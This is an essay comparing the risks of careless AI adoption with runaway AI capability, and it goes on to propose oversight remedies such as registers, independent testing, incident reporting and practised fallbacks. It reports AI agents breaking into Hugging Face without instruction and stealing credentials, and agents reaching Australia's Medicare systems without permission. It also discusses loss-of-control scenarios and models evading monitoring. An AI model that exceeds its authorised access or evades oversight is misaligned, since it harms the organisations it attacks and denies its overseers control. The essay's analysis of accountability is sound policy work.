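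A better version of the complaint, from Narayanan and Kapoor, is that precautions against runaway AI can make other dangers worse. If a government lets only a few licensed companies build powerful models, it has fewer companies to watch, but more hospitals and power companies will share the same models and their flaws. Some precautions avoid this conflict. Narayanan and Kapoor think incident reporting, for example, would help however AI develops.

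### Can people go back?

Dependence on a system varies more than the argument assumes. Social Security still runs on COBOL after several plans to modernise it, while the Pentagon moved most of its classified work off Claude in about six months. A system is probably hardest to give up when the people who knew the old method have left.

The risk of dependence is a good reason to examine a system before installing it. But it doesn't make unexamined adoption a more pressing danger than runaway capability, because a system that nobody could control would be harder to withdraw than any payroll program.

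### The incidents of 2026

The case for worrying about runaway AI became much stronger during 2026. On 16 July Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reports that the agent stole cloud and other internal credentials, but that the company had seen no evidence of tampering with its public models. Five days later OpenAI confirmed that its own agents were responsible, though nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI has since written that its safeguards must stay ahead of the risks from more capable systems and that this may require "pacing capabilities when needed".

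AI agents also reached a system in Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, without permission, and nobody told the government until months later. The delay may be as serious for accountability as the intrusion, because the government could not question anybody about an event it had not heard of. Officials also missed the best time to find out what the agents had reached, while memories and logs were fresh. By contrast, Hugging Face detected its own breach and announced it, so OpenAI had to answer within days. If the affected organisation doesn't notice an intrusion, outsiders depend on whoever ran the agents to disclose it.

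In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Dario Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing improvements in AI models. One is that companies increasingly use AI to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. He thinks this has drastically sped up progress since about the summer and could exceed people's ability to understand and control the results. The other is the attack on Hugging Face, which did little economic damage. He fears that in 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

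Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in AI, took Amodei's side of the debate in a paper published with colleagues the same month. The career advice group 80,000 Hours writes in *'Warning shots' for AI* that loss of control could cause a global catastrophe within the next one to ten years. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* describes two exercises in 2025 in which participants responded to an imagined loss of control at an AI company. The institute concluded that existing methods of monitoring and response lagged well behind what current and near-future models could do.

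Amodei's timetable is a worry rather than a measurement, and he runs a company that competes with OpenAI. The commentator Alberto notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that some readers dismissed the essay as marketing ahead of a share sale, while others thought its proposals far too weak. The agents' behaviour is better established than the forecast. It shows that models can already attack a target nobody gave them, but it is much weaker evidence that next year's models will be able to do so on a vast scale without anyone stopping them.

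The attack nevertheless weakens part of Narayanan and Kapoor's case. They think AI's risks come mainly from deployment, which takes years and so gives people time to adapt. But Hugging Face had not deployed OpenAI's agents. An agent can break into a hospital's computers before the hospital has reorganised its work around a useful tool, which may take ten years. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to their essay, makes the related objection that AI would not be continuous with past technologies merely because its effects arrived gradually.

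In a July 2026 talk, published in AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan said that his and Kapoor's approach holds "unless and until" there is a break with the past, for example through recursive self-improvement. They had expected AI to take on a larger part of AI research gradually, with no single turning point. Amodei believes that the change has begun. To settle this, researchers would have to measure how much faster models improve because AI helps to build them, and how long the improvement lasts, preferably without relying on the companies' own figures.

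Narayanan and Kapoor have another reason for doubting catastrophic misalignment. They argue that an organisation will not let a system make important decisions until it has performed reliably in less important ones, so a dangerously literal or senseless system would fail early. Careful organisations do behave this way, but several agencies in the American audits could not say which of their tools mattered most, let alone show that these tools had first proved reliable in less important work. If governments are adopting AI without examining it, there is less reason to accept this reassurance about runaway AI.

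People who blame careless adoption can also cite the Hugging Face attack as evidence. WeLiveSecurity (2026), a security company's blog, calls it a human failure to control the agents. OpenAI had given its agents room to act without enough monitoring to stop them. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company improved its alerts after the attack so that a serious warning would reach someone within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that its earlier arrangements were slower. Better arrangements for who monitors the agents and who can stop them might have limited the damage, but they would become less useful if models learned to evade monitoring.

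### Gradual disempowerment

Some researchers doubt that the two dangers are separate. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humanity could permanently lose control of its future without a sudden takeover, as people and organisations hand one task after another to AI.

Kulveit and colleagues begin with why economies and governments serve people even moderately well today. People vote, strike and choose what to buy. Institutions also need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which limits how badly even a dictator can treat them. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues think institutions' need for people protects them more than it seems to, since nobody has seen a modern society without it.

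Suppose AI becomes better and cheaper than people at nearly all work. Companies that keep people in charge lose business to those that don't. The state gets its money by taxing AI companies' profits, so it has less reason to care what citizens want. The companies use their wealth to influence the laws and public opinion that might have held them back. In the milder outcome, people remain comfortable but no longer decide much. In the worse one, they can't afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses can outbid them.

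An early step in this process looks a lot like unexamined adoption. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms to stop training people for work they think AI will soon take over. A power company that did this with its grid operators would find it harder each year to switch the AI off. But the full scenario depends on machines that outperform people at almost everything, which is a large advance in capability, so it can't support the claim that the danger requires no further progress in AI.

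Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, finds the scenario unlikely as it stands in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026). He objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes matters worse. They imagine a society that slides towards disaster without serious opposition, whereas history is full of strikes, bans, revolts and changes of mind. Kulveit and colleagues partly anticipated this objection, arguing that people might notice the problem and still fail to coordinate because economic pressure also acts on politics and culture.

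Jedlička is surely right that people resist. Anthropic took the Pentagon to court, and some workers who lose their jobs will object. But resistance depends on information. The sub-postmasters, for example, became much harder to ignore once they found one another. If agencies don't list their AI systems or explain decisions, people who might object will take longer to learn that they have something in common. Accountability gaps could therefore weaken the opposition that makes Jedlička doubt the scenario.

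### Damage that accumulates

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh makes a similar connection in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). She calls a risk decisive if one overwhelming event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, would cause the catastrophe. An accumulative risk comes from smaller harms that gradually weaken society until it can no longer absorb a shock. In her main scenario, these harms include manipulation, attacks on computer systems, surveillance, loss of trust, economic disruption and violations of rights.

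A calculation shows how this could happen unnoticed. Suppose a country has five independent protections against a long national blackout, and each fails one time in ten when the country needs it. All five would fail together once in 100,000 emergencies. Over ten years, operators let manual skills fade, put off repairs and rely on untested software, until each protection fails four times in ten. All five would then fail together about once in 98 emergencies, roughly 1,000 times as often. No single protection's decline caused most of that increase. If all five also came to depend on the same AI model, the risk could be much higher.

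This is only arithmetic, and no one has measured such a decline in a real country. Kasirzadeh's account also depends on how well society repairs itself between shocks. After a bad blackout, people usually demand better protection, so Jedlička's objection applies to her account as well. Narayanan and Kapoor say their concerns roughly match accumulative risk, but they think such harms are unlikely to be existential. They also attribute more of the harm to the ordinary course of capitalism and less to hackers and other hostile people than Kasirzadeh does.

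*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) proposed that the harms of existing AI might make other existential risks worse, and called for estimates of how much. The question is still open. If the effect is large, an inspector who makes a water company keep its manual valves also reduces the harm a runaway system could do, because staff could still run the water supply by hand if an agent attacked it.

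### Four meanings of "more pressing"

People who argue about which danger is more pressing often mean different things by "pressing". It can mean more likely, sooner, easier to address, or worse, and the answer depends on which meaning they have in mind.

| Meaning | Which comes first | What the answer assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Likelier | Unexamined adoption | Any serious harm counts, and not only catastrophe |
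| Sooner | Unexamined adoption | Harm already under way counts from today |
| More tractable | Unexamined adoption | Officials will use methods that already exist |
| Worse | Runaway capability | The chance of catastrophe is not negligible |

A wrongly refused benefit is far more likely than the end of civilisation, but that compares a small harm from unexamined adoption with the worst outcome of runaway capability. Small losses of control have also happened, for example at Hugging Face, and nobody has a sound estimate of how likely either danger is to cause a catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor compare catastrophic misalignment to an asteroid that astronomers thought in early 2025 had about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was always going to hit or miss, and more measurements removed the uncertainty. Research might similarly show that the risk from misaligned AI is zero.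 The analogy is fair, but a 2% chance was also a good reason to take the measurements quickly.

Unexamined adoption is also the earlier danger, because people are already living with its effects. But runaway capability may follow soon. If Amodei is right, agents could be capable of enormous damage between March and September 2027, before the European Union's postponed duties for AI in critical infrastructure begin. Narayanan expects large effects to take decades, which would give governments time to deal with adoption first and learn from it.

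Unexamined adoption is easier to address than runaway capability, mainly because engineers and auditors already know how to test a forecast, keep a backup and record who approved what. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop gradual disempowerment. Amodei's plan begins with outside evaluators inside AI companies, which Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to accept, but later requires cooperation between rival companies and then rival countries. President Trump has rejected a slowdown, according to Alberto, and a Chinese state newspaper called the proposal an attempt to hold China back. But institutions don't always do what they know how to do. The Pentagon, for example, has spent years failing to count its own AI workforce.

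How tractable each danger is also depends on who is trying to reduce it. A town water company can test its own software, but it can do nothing about recursive self-improvement. A company that trains the most capable models can limit what its agents can access, but it can't inspect every water company that uses them. Legislatures dividing their time and governments dividing their testing budgets therefore have to choose between the two dangers much more than most people do in their work.

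The strongest reason to put runaway capability first is its severity. Suppose careless adoption will kill 100,000 people worldwide over the next ten years, and a runaway system might kill a billion. The runaway system has the higher expected death toll if the probability of that catastrophe over the decade is above 1 in 10,000. But a government also has to consider how much its spending would reduce each danger. If a given budget could prevent half the deaths from careless adoption, it would save 50,000 people. If the same budget could reduce the probability of the catastrophe by only a hundredth of its value, it would save as many people on average only if that probability was at least 0.5% to begin with.

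These numbers are invented, and Narayanan and Kapoor would object to putting any number on the catastrophe. They argue that there are no similar past events to count and no reliable model to calculate from, so estimates are personal judgements that often differ by a factor of ten or more. In this example, an expert who estimates 0.1% and one who estimates 5% would spend the same budget on opposite priorities. Gradual disempowerment complicates the comparison further. If it is a real possibility and counts as a result of adoption, adoption might also end in a permanent catastrophe, and severity would no longer clearly favour prioritising either danger.

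## What would close the gaps, and at what cost?

People who disagree about which danger comes first can agree on much of what would make AI adoption safer. Most of the proposed remedies come from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking, which have used them for years. Each remedy matches one of the five questions an inspector can ask about an AI system.

| Question | Remedy | Who must act | Main cost |
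|---|---|---|---|
| Who knows? | A full register with a classified annex | Agencies, operators and regulators | Staff time to keep it current |
| Who tests? | Independent tests before use and after major updates | A tester outside the project | Delay and scarce experts |
| Who watches? | Compulsory incident reports | Users and suppliers | Embarrassment and legal risk |
| Who stops? | Practised fallback and exit plans | Operators | Paying for a second method |
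| Who answers? | A named official, and notice to legislators | Senior managers and ministers | Slower decisions and some risk of leaks |

### A register with a secret part

A useful register has an entry for each use of AI, because a model that is harmless in one office may be dangerous in another. Each entry gives the purpose, supplier, version and person responsible. The power company in the earlier example would have needed one entry for planning and another for setting reserves.

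An agency with secret systems could put those entries in a classified annex for cleared auditors and legislators, and publish only how many there are. Congress already uses a similar arrangement for one kind of military AI. If the Pentagon waives its review rules for an autonomous weapon, it must send the defence committees an unclassified notice within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, *The NDAA*, 2026). The notice describes the weapon, gives the reason for the waiver and says how long it should last. But the Pentagon doesn't have to tell the committees if the waiver lasts longer than expected. The campaign group Common Cause and two allied organisations want regular reports to Congress on the AI in classified systems and the policies that govern it (Common Cause, 2026).

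Existing registers have a mixed record. The Department of Veterans Affairs listed 40 uses of AI in 2023 and 229 in 2024, according to Harris's testimony for GAO, *Veterans Affairs* (2025). In December 2023 GAO had told the department to correct its list because required information was missing or wrong. The department still hadn't done so in September 2025. A register therefore needs somebody to check it against purchase records and network logs. The work is modest, since one person could write all 229 entries in about a year if each took a day.

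### Independent tests, repeated after updates

An independent tester works for neither the supplier nor the project manager, chooses the test cases, and reports to someone who can stop the purchase. In aviation, a regulator must certify a new type of aircraft before airlines can carry passengers in it, and must also approve major design changes. Flying has become very safe under this system, although better engines, training and air traffic control also contributed.

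The Boeing 737 MAX shows how safety checks can fail. The US regulator let Boeing's own employees do much of the checking. Late in development, Boeing made a flight-control program considerably more powerful, and key staff at the regulator did not learn how much it had changed. The program relied on a single sensor at a time and contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people. An AI tester runs the same risk of missing a major change when a supplier describes an update as minor.

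Repeating the full test after every update would take too long for most AI systems. A tester could instead keep a set of difficult cases hidden from the supplier and test each new version on them. The tester would repeat the full test only if the results changed noticeably or staff wanted to use the tool for something new.

Congress has ordered the Pentagon to build part of such a system. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, an annual law that sets defence policy, requires a standard method for assessing AI models by June 2027 and assessments of all major AI systems by January 2028. Basumallik and colleagues worry that this is slow when developers release new models many times a year. They also point out that a system counts as "major" only if at least 500 people in the department use it annually. The department might therefore have to assess a popular tool for editing emails but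 not a targeting tool with 40 users.

### Reporting incidents

In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. The operators misread their instruments and cut off emergency cooling water, but recovered in time. An engineer at the company that designed the reactor warned colleagues that the same thing could happen elsewhere, yet no clear warning reached the operators of similar plants. Eighteen months later, a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the operators made much the same mistake, and part of the reactor core melted. American nuclear companies then set up an institute to share such lessons. Plants must also notify the regulator of an emergency within an hour of declaring it.

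Sharing reports helps most when many operators use the same product. Suppose 200 power companies use one forecasting model, and each sees the same dangerous error once every five years. A single company could easily dismiss the error as bad luck, but a regulator that received every report would see 40 a year.

Operators have good reasons to keep quiet about failures, since a report may bring a fine or a lawsuit. Aviation deals with this by requiring airlines to report accidents and serious incidents, while letting pilots and controllers report smaller mistakes in confidence to NASA, which has run this scheme since 1976. The aviation regulator generally doesn't penalise people for unintentional violations that they report within ten days. An AI scheme could similarly require reports of serious failures and protect people who report near misses. It would still depend on somebody noticing the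 failure, and nobody reported the agents' intrusion into Australia's Medicare system to the government for months.

### Practised fallbacks and exits

A fallback plan would have kept the power company's older forecast available and had staff use it, perhaps one day every three months. An exit plan covers the loss of a supplier. It lists a replacement that staff have tested on the actual tasks, the steps for moving the data, and how long the move would take.

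Electricity companies have a fallback for a total blackout: generators that can start without power from the grid. American reliability rules require regular tests of these generators, but most of those in Texas had outages or other problems during the freeze of February 2021. Operators should therefore practise using a fallback in conditions like those in which they will need it. In HSToday's *Critical Infrastructure and the AI Control Problem*, Mark Bailey of the National Intelligence University recommends manual overrides, and exercises that feed an AI system false data and rare events. The advice is sensible, but he gives no results from a utility that has tried it.

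### A named official

For each important use, one senior person would sign a short document stating the system's purpose, test results and remaining risk. The signature would expire after a year or a major change. American civilian agencies already need something similar for high-impact AI.

Since 2016, British banks have had a stricter version, which gives senior managers written responsibilities and lets regulators fine them personally. In April 2018, TSB moved its customers to a new computer system over a weekend, and many of them couldn't use their accounts properly for weeks. Regulators later fined the bank £48.65 million and its former chief information officer £81,620. The rules let regulators hold a manager responsible for part of the badly prepared switchover, but didn't prevent it.

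The official also needs the authority to refuse and a budget for tests. Otherwise she, like the reviewer at the screen, may become what Elish called a moral crumple zone, a person blamed for failures she had little power to prevent.

### Telling legislators

Malik and colleagues propose that governments notify legislators within 72 hours of authorising an autonomous cyber weapon. Their scheme has four layers of accountability. The first three, which concern legal responsibility, identify the state whose system carried out an attack, the unit that deployed it, and the commander who authorised it and should have known what it would do. A government can satisfy all three without telling its own parliament anything. In the fourth, an oversight committee reviews the evidence about the unit and the commander, then publishes its conclusion with the secrets removed.

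The brief notice would confirm that officials had established who deployed and commanded the weapon and had weighed the expected harm against the military purpose. It would also describe the intended targets and the foreseeable damage to others. The committee could then question the reviewers in private. Malik and colleagues reason that an official can easily write a false summary, but several people will struggle to keep a false story consistent under questioning.

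They say they know of no direct test of this idea in secret oversight. Political scientists have long argued that legislators avoid expensive routine inspections and prefer to wait for someone to complain. A dated notice gives the committee something specific to respond to, but members might still file it without reading it.

The scheme's biggest weakness is that the duty begins only once the government has decided internally that a commander is responsible, so a government could avoid the duty by never deciding. Malik and colleagues would therefore tie the notice to the authorisation, which is a clear improvement. They would also let a minister postpone the committee's review during an operation, as Canada's law does. The United States could adopt the scheme by replacing the Pentagon's quarterly cyber briefing with a notice for each deployment.

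Even then, the scheme would cover only offensive cyber weapons that might affect civilian infrastructure. It excludes defensive tools, so officials would have a reason to call a weapon defensive. Congress would not have learned anything about Maven through the scheme before the strike on Minab. And because software can act in much less than 72 hours, the attack might be over before the notice arrived.

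### Rules for developers and rules for users

Most new American law on AI concerns the companies that develop it. Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits from 2028, and California passed laws on AI auditing in 2026. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, as the Associated Press reported. The accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court.

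Such audits can show whether a developer follows its own safety procedures, which matters most for runaway capability. But they can't show whether a model forecasts demand well on cold evenings in a particular city, or whether the control room has another forecast. Those questions require rules for users, such as the budget office's memoranda for civilian agencies and the European duties that start in December 2027.

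The defence authorisation bill for fiscal 2027 would regulate the Pentagon as a user of AI. The table combines the House committee's draft with the Senate committee's bill, as described by Basumallik and colleagues, Liang (2026) in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, and Field (2026) in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*.

| Question | House | Senate committee |
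|---|---|---|
| Who knows? | No matching provision among those described | Public reporting of other transaction agreements, as for ordinary contracts |
| Who tests? | New rules on testing and quick retesting | Realistic tests, with a role for the Pentagon's operational test office |
| Who watches? | A programme to report and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities | A repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses |
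| Who stops? | Procedures to identify who is responsible for ending a use of force | Means of intervention, termination and manual control |
| Who answers? | Procedures to identify who authorises and supervises it | "Ultimate human responsibility", with records of how systems select targets |

The House text is broader in the software it covers. The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, a draft from May, extends the Pentagon's autonomy policy to AI that supports or influences decisions about force. This includes target development, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems*. The draft would therefore cover Maven, which the current directive on autonomous weapons does not. But it would leave most of the details to the Pentagon and give it a year to write them.

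The Senate committee would write more of the rules into law and forbid AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. It would also give more work to the test office, whose budget the Pentagon has proposed cutting by two-thirds, according to Liang. Requiring more tests would have little effect if the office had no staff to run them.

None of this is law yet. The House narrowly passed its bill on 22 July with the incident programme still in it, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The full Senate has not voted on its version. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reported on 17 November that committee staff were negotiating a compromise, and that both bills expire if Congress doesn't finish by 3 January 2027. Democrats, who won both chambers in the November elections, would then start again. Jack Reed, who co-wrote the bill behind much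 of the Senate text, is in line to chair the Senate committee, so stricter rules could follow, though they would come later.

### The objections

Delay is the most serious drawback. Suppose a tool that detects incoming drones would save ten soldiers a month, and a thorough test takes three months. Suppose one tool in ten has a hidden fault that would kill 200 people before anyone noticed, and the test would find it. Testing would then save 20 lives on average, but the delay would lose 27, because nine tools in ten would have worked during those three months. If one tool in five has the fault, testing would save 40 lives and the delay would lose 24. Hegseth may be right about some tools and wrong about others, and he needs records of past tests and failures to tell which. An army can reduce the delay by giving the tool to a few units while the tests continue.

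Critics are also right that audits can become paperwork, especially if the company under audit chooses and pays the auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues studied this problem in a two-year experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013. Under the usual arrangement, auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. In the experimental group, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors reported far more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. Judging an AI model is harder than measuring smoke, but a state that requires AI audits could copy all three changes.

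Too few people have the skills to test AI, and fewer still also have security clearances. If the Pentagon had 40 testers with clearances and each full test took one person four months, they could do 120 tests a year. Testing each of the department's about 300 AI projects four times a year would require 1,200 tests and 400 testers.

Small utilities face a similar problem with money. A $200,000 test would cost a water company with 5,000 customers $40 per customer. If 100 such companies shared the test, each would pay $2,000, or 40 cents per customer, plus the cost of checking the model on its own equipment. A state government or an industry association would probably have to organise this.

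### Matching the checks to the danger

The usual reply to these objections is to sort uses of AI into tiers and examine the most dangerous ones thoroughly. If 30 of the Pentagon's 300 projects were in the top tier, 40 testers could test each of them four times a year. The tier should depend on how much harm a wrong output could do and how easily people could undo it. The power company's four uses of its forecast would need quite different checks:

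| Use | If the forecast is wrong | Can the company undo it? | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning, alongside two analysts | Planners waste some time | Yes, within a day | A register entry and a named owner |
| Scheduling repairs | Some repairs happen late | Usually, within weeks | Also a yearly test by the company |
| Buying power | The company loses money | No, but it can cap its purchases | Also a test after each major update |
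| Setting reserves | Part of a city may lose power | No | All of these, with independent tests, incident reports and a practised fallback |

These checks would probably have prevented the blackout. A test on very cold evenings would have shown that the updated model's error was 12%, compared with 4% for the earlier version, and the company could have kept the earlier one. With a 4% error, it would have forecast about 3,264 megawatts on the evening when customers drew 3,400. The shortfall of 136 megawatts would have been well within the company's reserve of 250.

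But tiering would have failed if the company had sorted the tool only once, because the tool belonged in the lowest tier when the manager approved it for planning. The control room would have needed a rule against using the forecast for reserves until someone reclassified the tool. The company should also have reviewed every tier when its analysts left, because mistakes they used to catch became harder to undo.

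Whoever assigns the tier also has a reason to choose a low one, since lower tiers are cheaper and quicker. The agriculture department could not show that it had reviewed which of its uses were high-impact. A regulator could discourage agencies and companies from setting tiers too low by inspecting a random sample of low-tier uses each year. The regulator would also have to count how many companies depend on the same model.

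The top tier would still be expensive. Suppose the two analysts and their older forecast cost $300,000 a year. The blackout cut off 150 megawatts, so if it lasted four hours, customers went without 600 megawatt-hours. At $10,000 per megawatt-hour, they lost $6 million, so keeping the analysts pays for itself if it prevents one such blackout every 20 years. The company would have to estimate how often it would prevent one from a handful of very cold evenings each winter.
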